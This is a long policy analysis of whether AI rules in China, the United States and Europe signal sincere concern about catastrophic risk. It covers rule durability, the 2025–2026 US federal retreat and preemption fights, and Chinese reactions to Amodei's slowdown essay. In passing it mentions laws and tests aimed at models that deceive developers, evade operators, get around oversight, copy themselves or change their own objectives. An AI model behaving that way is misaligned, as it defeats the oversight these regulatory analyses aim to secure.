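The draft might have little to do with catastrophe. The plans describe a law for the "healthy development" of AI. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), wants such a law to put innovation first and settle questions of data ownership, copyright and liability. Zhi would also move the rules on algorithm filing and security assessments from ministerial measures to a higher legal level, to give them more authority. Those assessments are mostly about content, so such a law could make censorship more durable and add nothing on loss of control. Dai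 Xin of Peking University, interviewed in the same article, calls a sound legal framework an important basis for China's international credibility in AI, which even a government with no fear of catastrophe would value.

How well a government keeps its promises may also depend on its political system. One view is that a one-party state can't bind itself, because no court or opposition party can stop its leaders from changing their minds. The counterargument is that no election can bring its critics to power, so it has fewer occasions to reverse course.

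China's record on AI gives the reply little support. Singer and Sheehan divide the years from 2017 to mid-2025 into four eras, with three changes of direction, all under Xi, while the American presidency changed hands twice between 2018 and mid-2025. Chinese reversals can also be severe. During the crackdown that began in 2020, Beijing wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. American elections come on known dates, so a rival can at least prepare for them.

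But Beijing kept its controls on political content through all these phases, even when it softened the rules to help its companies. The controls the leadership cares about most seem to last, whatever their legal form. Evidence of why China adopted a rule is therefore also some of the best evidence of whether the rule will last. A duty to prevent loss of control over AI would probably be safe if the leaders feared loss of control as much as they fear dissent, and easy to drop if they had adopted it for diplomatic reasons.

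### What keeps a rule in place

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule sometimes defend it. Suppose a developer spent €1 million setting up a compliance team that costs €300,000 a year to run. Repeal would save the developer €300,000 a year but would not return the million, and it would let a new competitor enter the market without spending that million. The developer has a financial reason to oppose repeal only if keeping the competitor out is worth more than €300,000 a year. This incentive gives the American state laws little protection, since they already exempt small newcomers from most duties.

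Agencies have a steadier interest in keeping the rules they administer. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order in which Chinese agencies sign a major regulation helps determine their budgets and their officials' careers. The CAC signed the 2023 measures first and registered 64 generative AI services that year and 238 the next, so it would lose a lot if Beijing abolished the register. In Brussels, the omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, and under a recital in the EU's published text the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage changes the normal budget process, so the people who set the budget can still refuse the money. An observer can check whether the money was provided by counting the staff the office actually hires.

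Similar requirements in foreign markets can also help a domestic rule last. If a company must already assess the risk of losing control of the models it sells in Europe, it would save very little from the repeal of a similar duty in California, so it has little reason to lobby for it.

These forces make a rule a better guide to how a government will act in the future, but they make the rule's survival weaker evidence of concern. Even an indifferent government will leave a rule in place if nobody is trying to remove it. Survival is stronger evidence of concern when the rule has withstood a serious attempt at repeal, especially if leaders had to give up something else to save it.

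### Flexible rules and honest uncertainty

A government that takes a danger seriously but doesn't yet understand it may choose rules that it can easily change. Zhi makes a version of this argument for China, saying that a unified law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how people use it and how well the existing rules work. Until then, in Zhi's view, narrow rules can deal with problems as they appear. The EU's experience with high-risk AI supports the argument, since legislators set dates for duties before anyone had written the technical details, and then had to move the dates. A government that feared catastrophe might also want rules that it could tighten within weeks of an accident.

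Flexibility should not count heavily against a government, because concerned governments may choose easily changed rules almost as often as unconcerned ones. Suppose 70 percent of concerned governments and 80 percent of unconcerned ones would choose such a rule. An observer who initially thought there was a 40 percent chance that a government was concerned should lower that estimate to only 37 percent after seeing it choose one.

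The observer can learn more from which parts of the rule are flexible. Uncertainty about technology is a reason to leave test methods and thresholds open, but a much weaker reason to leave open whether developers must test for loss of control at all. New York's act separates such details from the basic duties fairly well. Its new office can write further rules without another vote, while the basic duties stay in force until legislators change them. China's interim measures let the ministries change both.

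Other countries can also learn from how a government uses its flexibility to change rules. In its best-known revision, in 2023, the CAC loosened a draft after companies and scholars objected. If its next revision followed an accident at a Chinese laboratory and added a test for whether AI models can copy themselves, that would be good evidence that Beijing had kept its rules flexible in order to respond to danger.

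## Reading a divided country: the US retreat of 2025, state laws and federal preemption

For about fifteen months, the only national American rule on frontier AI was an executive order, the legal form that is easiest to undo. President Joe Biden issued it in October 2023, and it required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Over the next two years California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws, while the White House tried to stop states from passing AI laws it considered burdensome. Observers abroad therefore see conflicting evidence about whether the United States takes catastrophic risk seriously.

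### What the federal government did

| Date | Step | What it required of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revoked the 2023 order | Ended the reporting duty |
| 11 February 2025 | The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI | Nothing |
| 3 June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nothing |
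| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Nothing |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on AI and cybersecurity | Nothing, but invited them to share new models early |
| 12 June 2026 | Export control directive | Blocked access to two Anthropic models for people who aren't US citizens |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Nothing binding, but six companies promised controls and audits |

The revocation is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because Trump rescinded dozens of Biden's orders that day and did not single out AI. A new president who feared AI might also have revoked the order but would probably have replaced it soon, whereas Trump's own order on testing frontier models came more than sixteen months later.

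In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The speech is some evidence of the administration's priorities. The US refusal to sign the summit statement is almost no evidence of them, because the statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. A government that feared catastrophe could have refused to sign because the statement said so little about it.

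When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the safety institute's new name, he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute kept testing models, however, so its new name was a poor guide to its work. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" of approach.

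The Action Plan opens by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance" (extract annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2025). The plan recommends that federal agencies restrict AI funding for states with burdensome rules. It also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for testing frontier models for national-security risks, though CSIS found few concrete details of how the administration would do this.

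### The campaign against state laws

An executive order can't override a state statute, so the White House first turned to Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Before Thanksgiving Trump urged Republicans to put a federal AI standard in the annual defence bill, according to Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025), but that effort also failed.

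The December order was the fallback, and it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*. The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was due to list the "onerous" laws by 11 March.

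The lawsuits that followed had little to do with catastrophe. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law that the December order mentioned by name. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that the federal government had never before directly joined a suit against a state AI law. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said models should not have to alter truthful output to comply with diversity policies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

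In May, Colorado's legislators introduced a compromise bill that dropped compulsory bias audits and moved the start date from June 2026 to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which took effect on 1 August with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department again backed xAI, as Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and that the company appealed. The ruling therefore leaves open how far states may regulate AI.

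By the motive test, these cases are evidence of what the administration thinks about discrimination law and free speech. A president who feared runaway AI could have brought both. A federal suit against California's SB 53 would be more relevant to whether the administration takes catastrophic risk seriously, and AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* (2026) lists that law among those the task force was assessing. Even then, the government might argue that only Congress should regulate a national industry, which is compatible with fear of catastrophe.

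States kept legislating despite the threats. Legislators had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026), which cites the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois enacted its frontier law, the strictest of the three, seven months after the order.

Illinois risked federal money by passing its law, but this doesn't necessarily make the law stronger evidence of concern than California's, because defying Trump can also win votes in a Democratic state. In the earlier example of a cheap rule, with a cost of 1 and a side benefit of 0.5, a legislature would pass the rule if it valued the added safety at 0.5 or more. If the risk of losing grants adds 3 to the cost, that threshold rises to 3.5. If the votes are worth 3 to the legislators, the threshold falls back to 0.5, and the law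 is no better evidence than before.

### What the June 2026 order requires

The order of 2 June 2026 places no duty on developers. Its opening section, in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praises the administration for refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The instructions that follow are for federal agencies, which must

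- strengthen the defences of government computer systems;
- form a clearinghouse with companies to find and fix software flaws;
- work out how to measure the hacking abilities of AI models, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary programme in which developers share such models with the government.

The last two were due within 60 days (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). Developers who take part give the government access up to 30 days before their other partners (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order also encourages them to give early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

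A government that thought runaway AI was science fiction would still want all of this to protect its power grid from hackers. The order came two months after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. During those two months Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further in public than the order does. He spoke of a process in which companies would release powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes this as the first time the administration had explored government review of models before release. Hassett's idea was much better evidence of concern than the order that came out of it.

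Experts disagreed about how much had changed. In deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Nitansha Bansal called the order "a landmark shift toward caution", while Steven Tiell said it would leave a gap in AI governance. An essay in The Diplomat, reposted on QOSHE as *Trump's New AI Order Raises the Stakes in China-US Tech Competition* (2026), read the order as a sign that Washington now treats advanced models as strategic assets. Sheehan thought direct contact between government testers and companies was worth expanding, since Chinese regulators had learned a lot from similar meetings.

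The tests can't settle this disagreement because foreigners can't read them. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House went over the finished framework with leading companies but said it had no plans to publish it. If the framework leaked, it would be an index, since nobody wrote it to impress Beijing, and any test in it for models that evade their operators would be good evidence of concern.

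The export control directive of 12 June is the only step in the table that imposed a real burden on a developer. It barred Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen, so the administration was evidently willing to make a leading American company lose business for the sake of security. But keeping a powerful tool away from rivals also helps a country win a race, so the directive is little evidence that the administration feared losing control of AI.

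In the September accord, Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Making it legally binding would be a much stronger signal of sincere concern.

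Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. For now, the new term has the old statutory definition of AI, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. A foreign analyst who searches American documents for signs of worry about superintelligence will now find the phrase throughout them, but it is no more informative than the safety institute's new name was in 2025.

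### Bills to replace the state laws

In March 2026, the White House proposed a national AI law that included preemption of state laws. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists six other topics (children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and jobs), and catastrophic risk is not among them.

Catastrophic risk is central to the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft uses California's thresholds for catastrophic harm and for developers' revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks that cover, among other things, the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They would also face an audit every six months, according to Tech Times'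 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while Illinois will require one a year.

Fines could reach $1 million per day, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the state counted it as a single violation.

In exchange, the draft would bar states from enforcing their own laws on the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned minimum standards into maximum ones, because states couldn't respond to new dangers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure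 AI praised its attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, but none of the three state laws lets officials block a model at all. The draft is evidence of what one developer would accept, and would be evidence about the government only if legislators adopted it.

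The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 have said they want stricter AI rules, but any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light ones, as Londono (2026) points out approvingly in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but thinks a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are possible.

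Preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them now looks unlikely, given the 99–1 vote and the Democratic majorities. A strict federal law without preemption would probably need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. That leaves a bargain in which the president gets preemption and Congress gets federal duties, roughly as in the June draft.

### How other capitals responded

Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, which about sixty countries signed, including China, France and India. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on national security. The prime minister's spokesman denied knowing the American reasons. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS treats the renaming of the British and American institutes as part of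 the same trend as the summits' shift from safety towards investment and adoption. But British ministers presented their change as a sharper focus on serious risks and dropped work on bias and free speech, which a government worried about catastrophe could also have done.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI on the same day as Vance's speech. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the reason was European competitiveness, not American pressure. Officials must have prepared the withdrawal before Vance spoke, which partly supports her explanation, but the new administration's views were already well known. In July 2025, when companies asked for a delay to the EU AI Act, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". Four months later the Commission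 proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses.

The systemic-risk duties nevertheless started on schedule that August. By then they had become politically riskier for European leaders, because they mostly burden American companies and could provoke a quarrel with Washington. Letting them start was therefore slightly better evidence of concern than it would have been under Biden.

By contrast, the American retreat weakened the evidence from China. Three days after the Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Because the United States was attacking safety talk, China could look responsible more easily. This raised *B* in the separation condition, so a Chinese statement about AI risk aimed at foreigners in late 2025 is weaker evidence of sincere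 concern than the same statement in 2023.

### Three rules for a split signal

An observer who has to reduce all this to one judgement about the United States could use any of three rules:

- *Foreign policy*: trust the level of government that conducts it, which is the federal one.
- *Binding law*: trust the level whose law binds the companies.
- *Balance of opinion*: treat the conflict as evidence of how opinion is divided, and average the two levels.

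The table applies them to the earlier example, in which California's narrow duty on loss of control led an analyst to raise the probability of concern to 80 percent for the state's legislators and 46 percent for the president. For simplicity, the president alone decides on federal law, the estimate for the legislators stays at 80 percent, and the average gives the two estimates equal weight. A bare override cancels California's duty and puts nothing in its place. Suppose 30 percent of concerned presidents and 70 percent of unconcerned ones would sign one. If the override comes with an equal federal duty, suppose 60 percent of concerned presidents and 40 percent of unconcerned ones would sign it, since even an unconcerned president might accept the duty in exchange for getting rid of other state laws.

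| Rule | Before an override | After a bare override | After an override with an equal federal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 46 percent | 27 percent | 56 percent |
| Binding law | 80 percent | 27 percent | 56 percent |
| Balance of opinion | 63 percent | 53 percent | 68 percent |

The binding-law rule gives odd results as a measure of belief. Its score falls by 53 points after a bare override, which removes the companies' duties, although no Californian legislator has changed their mind. It falls by 24 points even after an override that keeps those duties exactly the same. The rule is much better for judging what American companies must do to reduce the risk, but an observer can judge that directly by comparing the duties under each override.

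The average has a different weakness. It doesn't describe anyone who can make a decision, and its weights are arbitrary. If the president counts for 80 percent instead of half, the score is 53 percent before the override and 37 percent after an override that barely passes. But the balance of opinion can help predict American policy several years ahead, when other people will hold office. The Senate's 99–1 vote is useful for this because it showed that many members of the president's party would not give up state regulation without getting something in return.

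The choice of rule can change what a rival does. In the earlier example of a race, country A needed an 11 percent chance that B would hold back in order to hold back itself, and it thought there was a 30 percent chance that a concerned B would trust A enough to hold back. If B is the United States, every rule gives a chance above 11 percent before the override, so A holds back. After a bare override, the first two rules give 8 percent and A races, while the average gives 16 percent and A holds back.

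Here A should use the foreign-policy rule. California can make a developer write a safety framework, but it can't sign a treaty or slow the country's AI programme in return for Chinese restraint. A government that held back because Californians were worried would be relying on people who couldn't offer restraint in return. But if it wanted to know whether an American laboratory was likely to hide a dangerous accident this year, it would care much more about which duties were in force than about who had written them.

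These examples also show why an observer shouldn't judge a law by the word "preemption" alone. If Congress passed something like the June draft, newspapers could truthfully report that it had overridden California's AI safety law. An analyst who saw only the headline might lower the estimate to 27 percent, when 56 or more would be closer, because the draft's audits and daily fines go beyond what California requires. The analyst would still have to find out what happens after the three years, including whether the federal duties would outlast the ban on state ones.

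## How Chinese officials and scholars read Western rules

China is the most important foreign audience for an American safety law because it is the rival that would have to match any American restraint. Chinese officials and researchers have often said publicly how they interpret Western AI policy. But the best-documented reaction is to an essay by the head of an American company, and that reaction is only indirect evidence of how they would interpret a law.

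### The EU AI Act and the American state laws

The July 2026 article on the *Qiushi* website treats the EU AI Act as a warning about over-regulation, but it also treats the lack of American rules as a danger. Someone who saw Western safety rules only as protectionism would have little reason to want more of them in the United States. But one article on a party website can't represent Chinese legal scholarship, and law professors may well see the Act's systemic-risk duties differently.

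Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, an American paper, argued that the California bill was more likely to become a model for Chinese regulators than to help China overtake the United States. Two years after Newsom vetoed the bill, China had no binding duty on loss of control, so its regulators had not copied the part most relevant to catastrophic risk.

It is even harder to tell how Chinese officials and scholars read the later state laws. The Chinese commentators who attacked American AI companies in September 2026 were discussing a plan for the whole industry, so their remarks can't show how Chinese lawyers read SB 53 or the New York and Illinois acts. The commentators might not dismiss a statute in the same terms.

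### Two ministries with opposite complaints

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and called the advisory an attempt to build a monopoly under the pretext of security. The ministry offered talks on equal terms, but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

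The defence ministry had made a different complaint in March, when a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the spokesperson Jiang Bin replied that weapons must stay under human control "to avoid technological runaway". China gave up nothing by making this statement, as with its other statements on military AI.

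The commerce ministry accused the United States of using security as an excuse, while the defence ministry implied in its answer that the United States wasn't careful enough. An American law limiting what the Pentagon may do with AI would address the defence ministry's complaint but not the commerce ministry's.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

American AI leaders had talked about slowing down for months before Beijing objected. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found that mainstream Chinese media covered some of these statements, but that the statements led to no official response or major policy debate.

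On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report from the state newspaper Global Times, quotes his aim of slowing China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

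Beijing responded two days later. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. The Global Times called the essay a Cold War "script" ("playbook" in other translations). *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper's editorial accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global governance and argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial thus treated loss of control as a real danger, or at least as a useful argument, even while attacking an AI safety proposal.

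One news report wrongly suggests that a second Chinese ministry criticized Amodei's proposed slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the ministry had used nearly the same words about the advisory on distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

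Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that officials and state media were mostly objecting to how Amodei and others talk about China. They expect that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. The timing supports them, since Beijing had not objected to the summer's calls for a slowdown. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because the September essay also drew much more attention and came twelve days before Xi was due to meet Trump.

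### Scepticism outside the government

In the wider technology and policy community, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about a slowdown but not outright rejection. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing development as one response. People may adjust what they say when they expect foreigners to hear it, so these conversations are weaker evidence than a Chinese-language proposal to colleagues. They still count against the view that China had rejected all cooperation on safety.

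Most of the doubts about motive concerned commercial interests. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from fast-improving Chinese open-source models. According to People's Daily Online, Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, gave a more general explanation. Once people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, Liu said, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the industry. Liu still thought that long-term risks deserved serious attention.

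Others thought the plan would fail whatever its motive. The industry analyst Ma Jihua says in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. This is the same trust dilemma that governments face, but between companies.

Some of the angriest comments came from engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works on code that makes models run efficiently at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post, and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it,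 so the episode is very weak evidence of what the company's leaders think.

Liu expects AI to write his kind of code as well as he does within a year, and says he has joined a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He fears that a few companies will own the best AI and everyone else will have only weak versions. His post suggests that Chinese engineers worry about who will control AI, though an American might take it as proof that they don't worry about AI.

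### Why a proposal aimed at the observer is a weak signal

Amodei's essay was a company's proposal that the American government had not adopted, but the reaction to it helps explain how Beijing might respond to a law with the same two parts.

Holding back a rival is a side benefit, *m* in the separation condition. A sender that doesn't fear AI might still propose a slowdown that could weaken its main competitor. The table compares three proposals, using illustrative probabilities.

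| What the sender proposes | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | 40 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown alone | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 80 percent |
| A slowdown and chip controls on the observer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 50 percent |
| Chip controls alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 29 percent |

The combined proposal is still some evidence of concern. Someone who feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would want this combination, and Amodei says he fears both.

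His plan also limited what the United States would give up. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and chip controls widen the gap to fourteen. If the American companies then slow down by four months, they are still ten months ahead, two more than when they started. They would have sacrificed some progress without losing any of their original lead over China, which is what a government that cares only about the race would value most.

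Beijing could therefore fully believe the warnings about the danger and still refuse to cooperate, because cooperating would mean holding back while its rival's lead grew. In the two-lab model discussed earlier, a competitor's warnings also lose credibility if it discloses only the alarming evidence.

### Whether export controls taint the safety laws

SB 53 and American export controls don't depend on each other, so the controls don't weaken the law as evidence in the same way. California's legislators can't restrict chip exports, and the federal government can do so without any safety law. An American government that cared only about staying ahead of China could have imposed the controls without placing safety duties on its own companies. The controls therefore don't explain why California requires developers to report models that deceive them.

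The exception is the duty to protect model weights. A Chinese reader could reasonably group it with the chip controls, because it also helps the United States win the AI race, and could therefore discount it as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk without discounting the rest of the law.

Export controls can still weaken a law's value as evidence by making Chinese analysts more suspicious before they read it. If resentment of the chip controls had lowered an observer's starting estimate that the concern was sincere from 40 percent to 20, the narrow duty in the earlier example would raise it to 60 percent instead of 80. The lower starting point would be partly a mistake, because a government that feared AI might also want to keep advanced chips from a rival it didn't trust.

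A federal safety law could be weak evidence of sincere concern about catastrophic risk if Congress combined it with measures to contain China. Suppose some senators accepted testing requirements only because the same bill tightened chip controls. A Chinese analyst could then say that Congress passed the requirements in order to contain China, and would be partly right. The same requirements in a separate bill would be stronger evidence of concern, even if Congress passed the chip controls that same week.

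### The case for suspicion and a reply

A Chinese sceptic can build a good case against American sincerity from public events that could all have happened even if nobody involved was afraid of AI. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper that advised Washington to slow down China's AI instead of seeking dialogue, as Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained. Four months later its chief executive again asked for measures to slow China, this time in an essay about safety. His company was then losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and preparing for a possible stock market debut, and the American president was saying that whoever wins AI wins.

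The May paper also supports the best reply, which is that Anthropic didn't need to add a slowdown to justify restrictions on China, since it had already asked for them without offering to slow itself down. Adding one invited the government to restrict Anthropic's own work. A sceptic could answer that frightened politicians are more likely to approve export controls, and that talking about a slowdown requires no sacrifice until someone slows down.

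*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both published essays on 30 November saying that their companies had slowed down. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, and Altman said that OpenAI's slowdown came "at a real competitive cost". If so, Ma's prediction that no company would slow down failed in less than three months.

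The delays are better evidence than the September essay, but a Chinese reader still has reason for doubt. Outsiders can't easily check the delays, and Anthropic spent some of the time protecting its model weights, which also helps it against competitors.

Zhang thinks many Chinese analysts underestimate how strongly Americans hold their beliefs. Political analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and opinion polls, and expect to find a coordinated plan against China. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Amodei simply thinks democracies should lead in a technology this powerful. The attendee was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

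If Zhang is right, the hostility that the sceptics see is real, but they are wrong about its cause. Amodei can sincerely want China to stay behind and also sincerely fear runaway AI. This is a good defence of his sincerity, but sincerity alone gives Beijing no reason to accept a plan to hold China back.

### What Chinese commentators say they want

On 2 December, senior Chinese advisers discussed the November essays at a forum in Hong Kong. Faisal, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen as saying that "development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That exception covers much of his 2021 warning about machines that improve themselves. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, cautioned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

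The official account of the forum, published by 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, left out the argument about slowing down. It reported calls for cooperation and for turning broad principles into clear laws and practical standards.

Chinese officials most often ask for equal treatment. In June the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Premier Li Qiang made a similar appeal in 2025, when he warned against an "exclusive game". Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times that governance must not become a tool for locking in an existing lead. At a defence forum in Beijing, the former ambassador Cui Tiankai said the two countries should build a dialogue on AI, ABC News reports.

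These requests partly test American sincerity, but China would want these things anyway. Beijing would like to buy better chips whatever it thinks of Washington's motives, so lifting the export controls might not increase its trust. The United States could also sincerely fear catastrophic risk from AI and still refuse to sell the chips. A fairer test is whether a rule treats companies alike regardless of nationality. The EU's systemic-risk duties come close to passing, because they depend on the computing power used to train a model.

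Liu Shengyu wants companies to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. This demand is the hardest for a safety law to satisfy, because the American and European laws require developers to guard the weights of their most capable models. A government that feared that terrorists would get AI-designed weapons would keep that requirement, so refusing Liu's demand isn't evidence of bad faith.

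Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market forces, rather than a few chief executives, should decide how fast AI develops. He suggested regulating it like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for technical innovation. Aviation regulators can learn from crashes in other countries because investigators publish their findings. An American law that required developers to publish test results that reveal dangers, in enough detail for researchers in Beijing to repeat the tests, would give Gong some of the evidence he wants. SB 53 requires only summaries, which companies may redact.

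## What inexpensive rules, and rules from countries with few frontier developers, can still do

When the United States or China restrains its frontier developers, it risks its position in the AI race. Most governments have no such position to risk, because advanced model development remains concentrated in a small number of countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If one of these governments passed the strictest AI law in the world, the burden would fall mostly on foreign developers. An observer should therefore find out whom a rule burdens before treating its strictness as evidence of sincere concern.

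### Who pays for the European rules

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites an estimate that 12 developers, seven of them American and one European, have trained models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. American chatbots also get more than 95 percent of Europe's chatbot traffic, so American companies will pay most of the compliance costs and face most of the possible fines.

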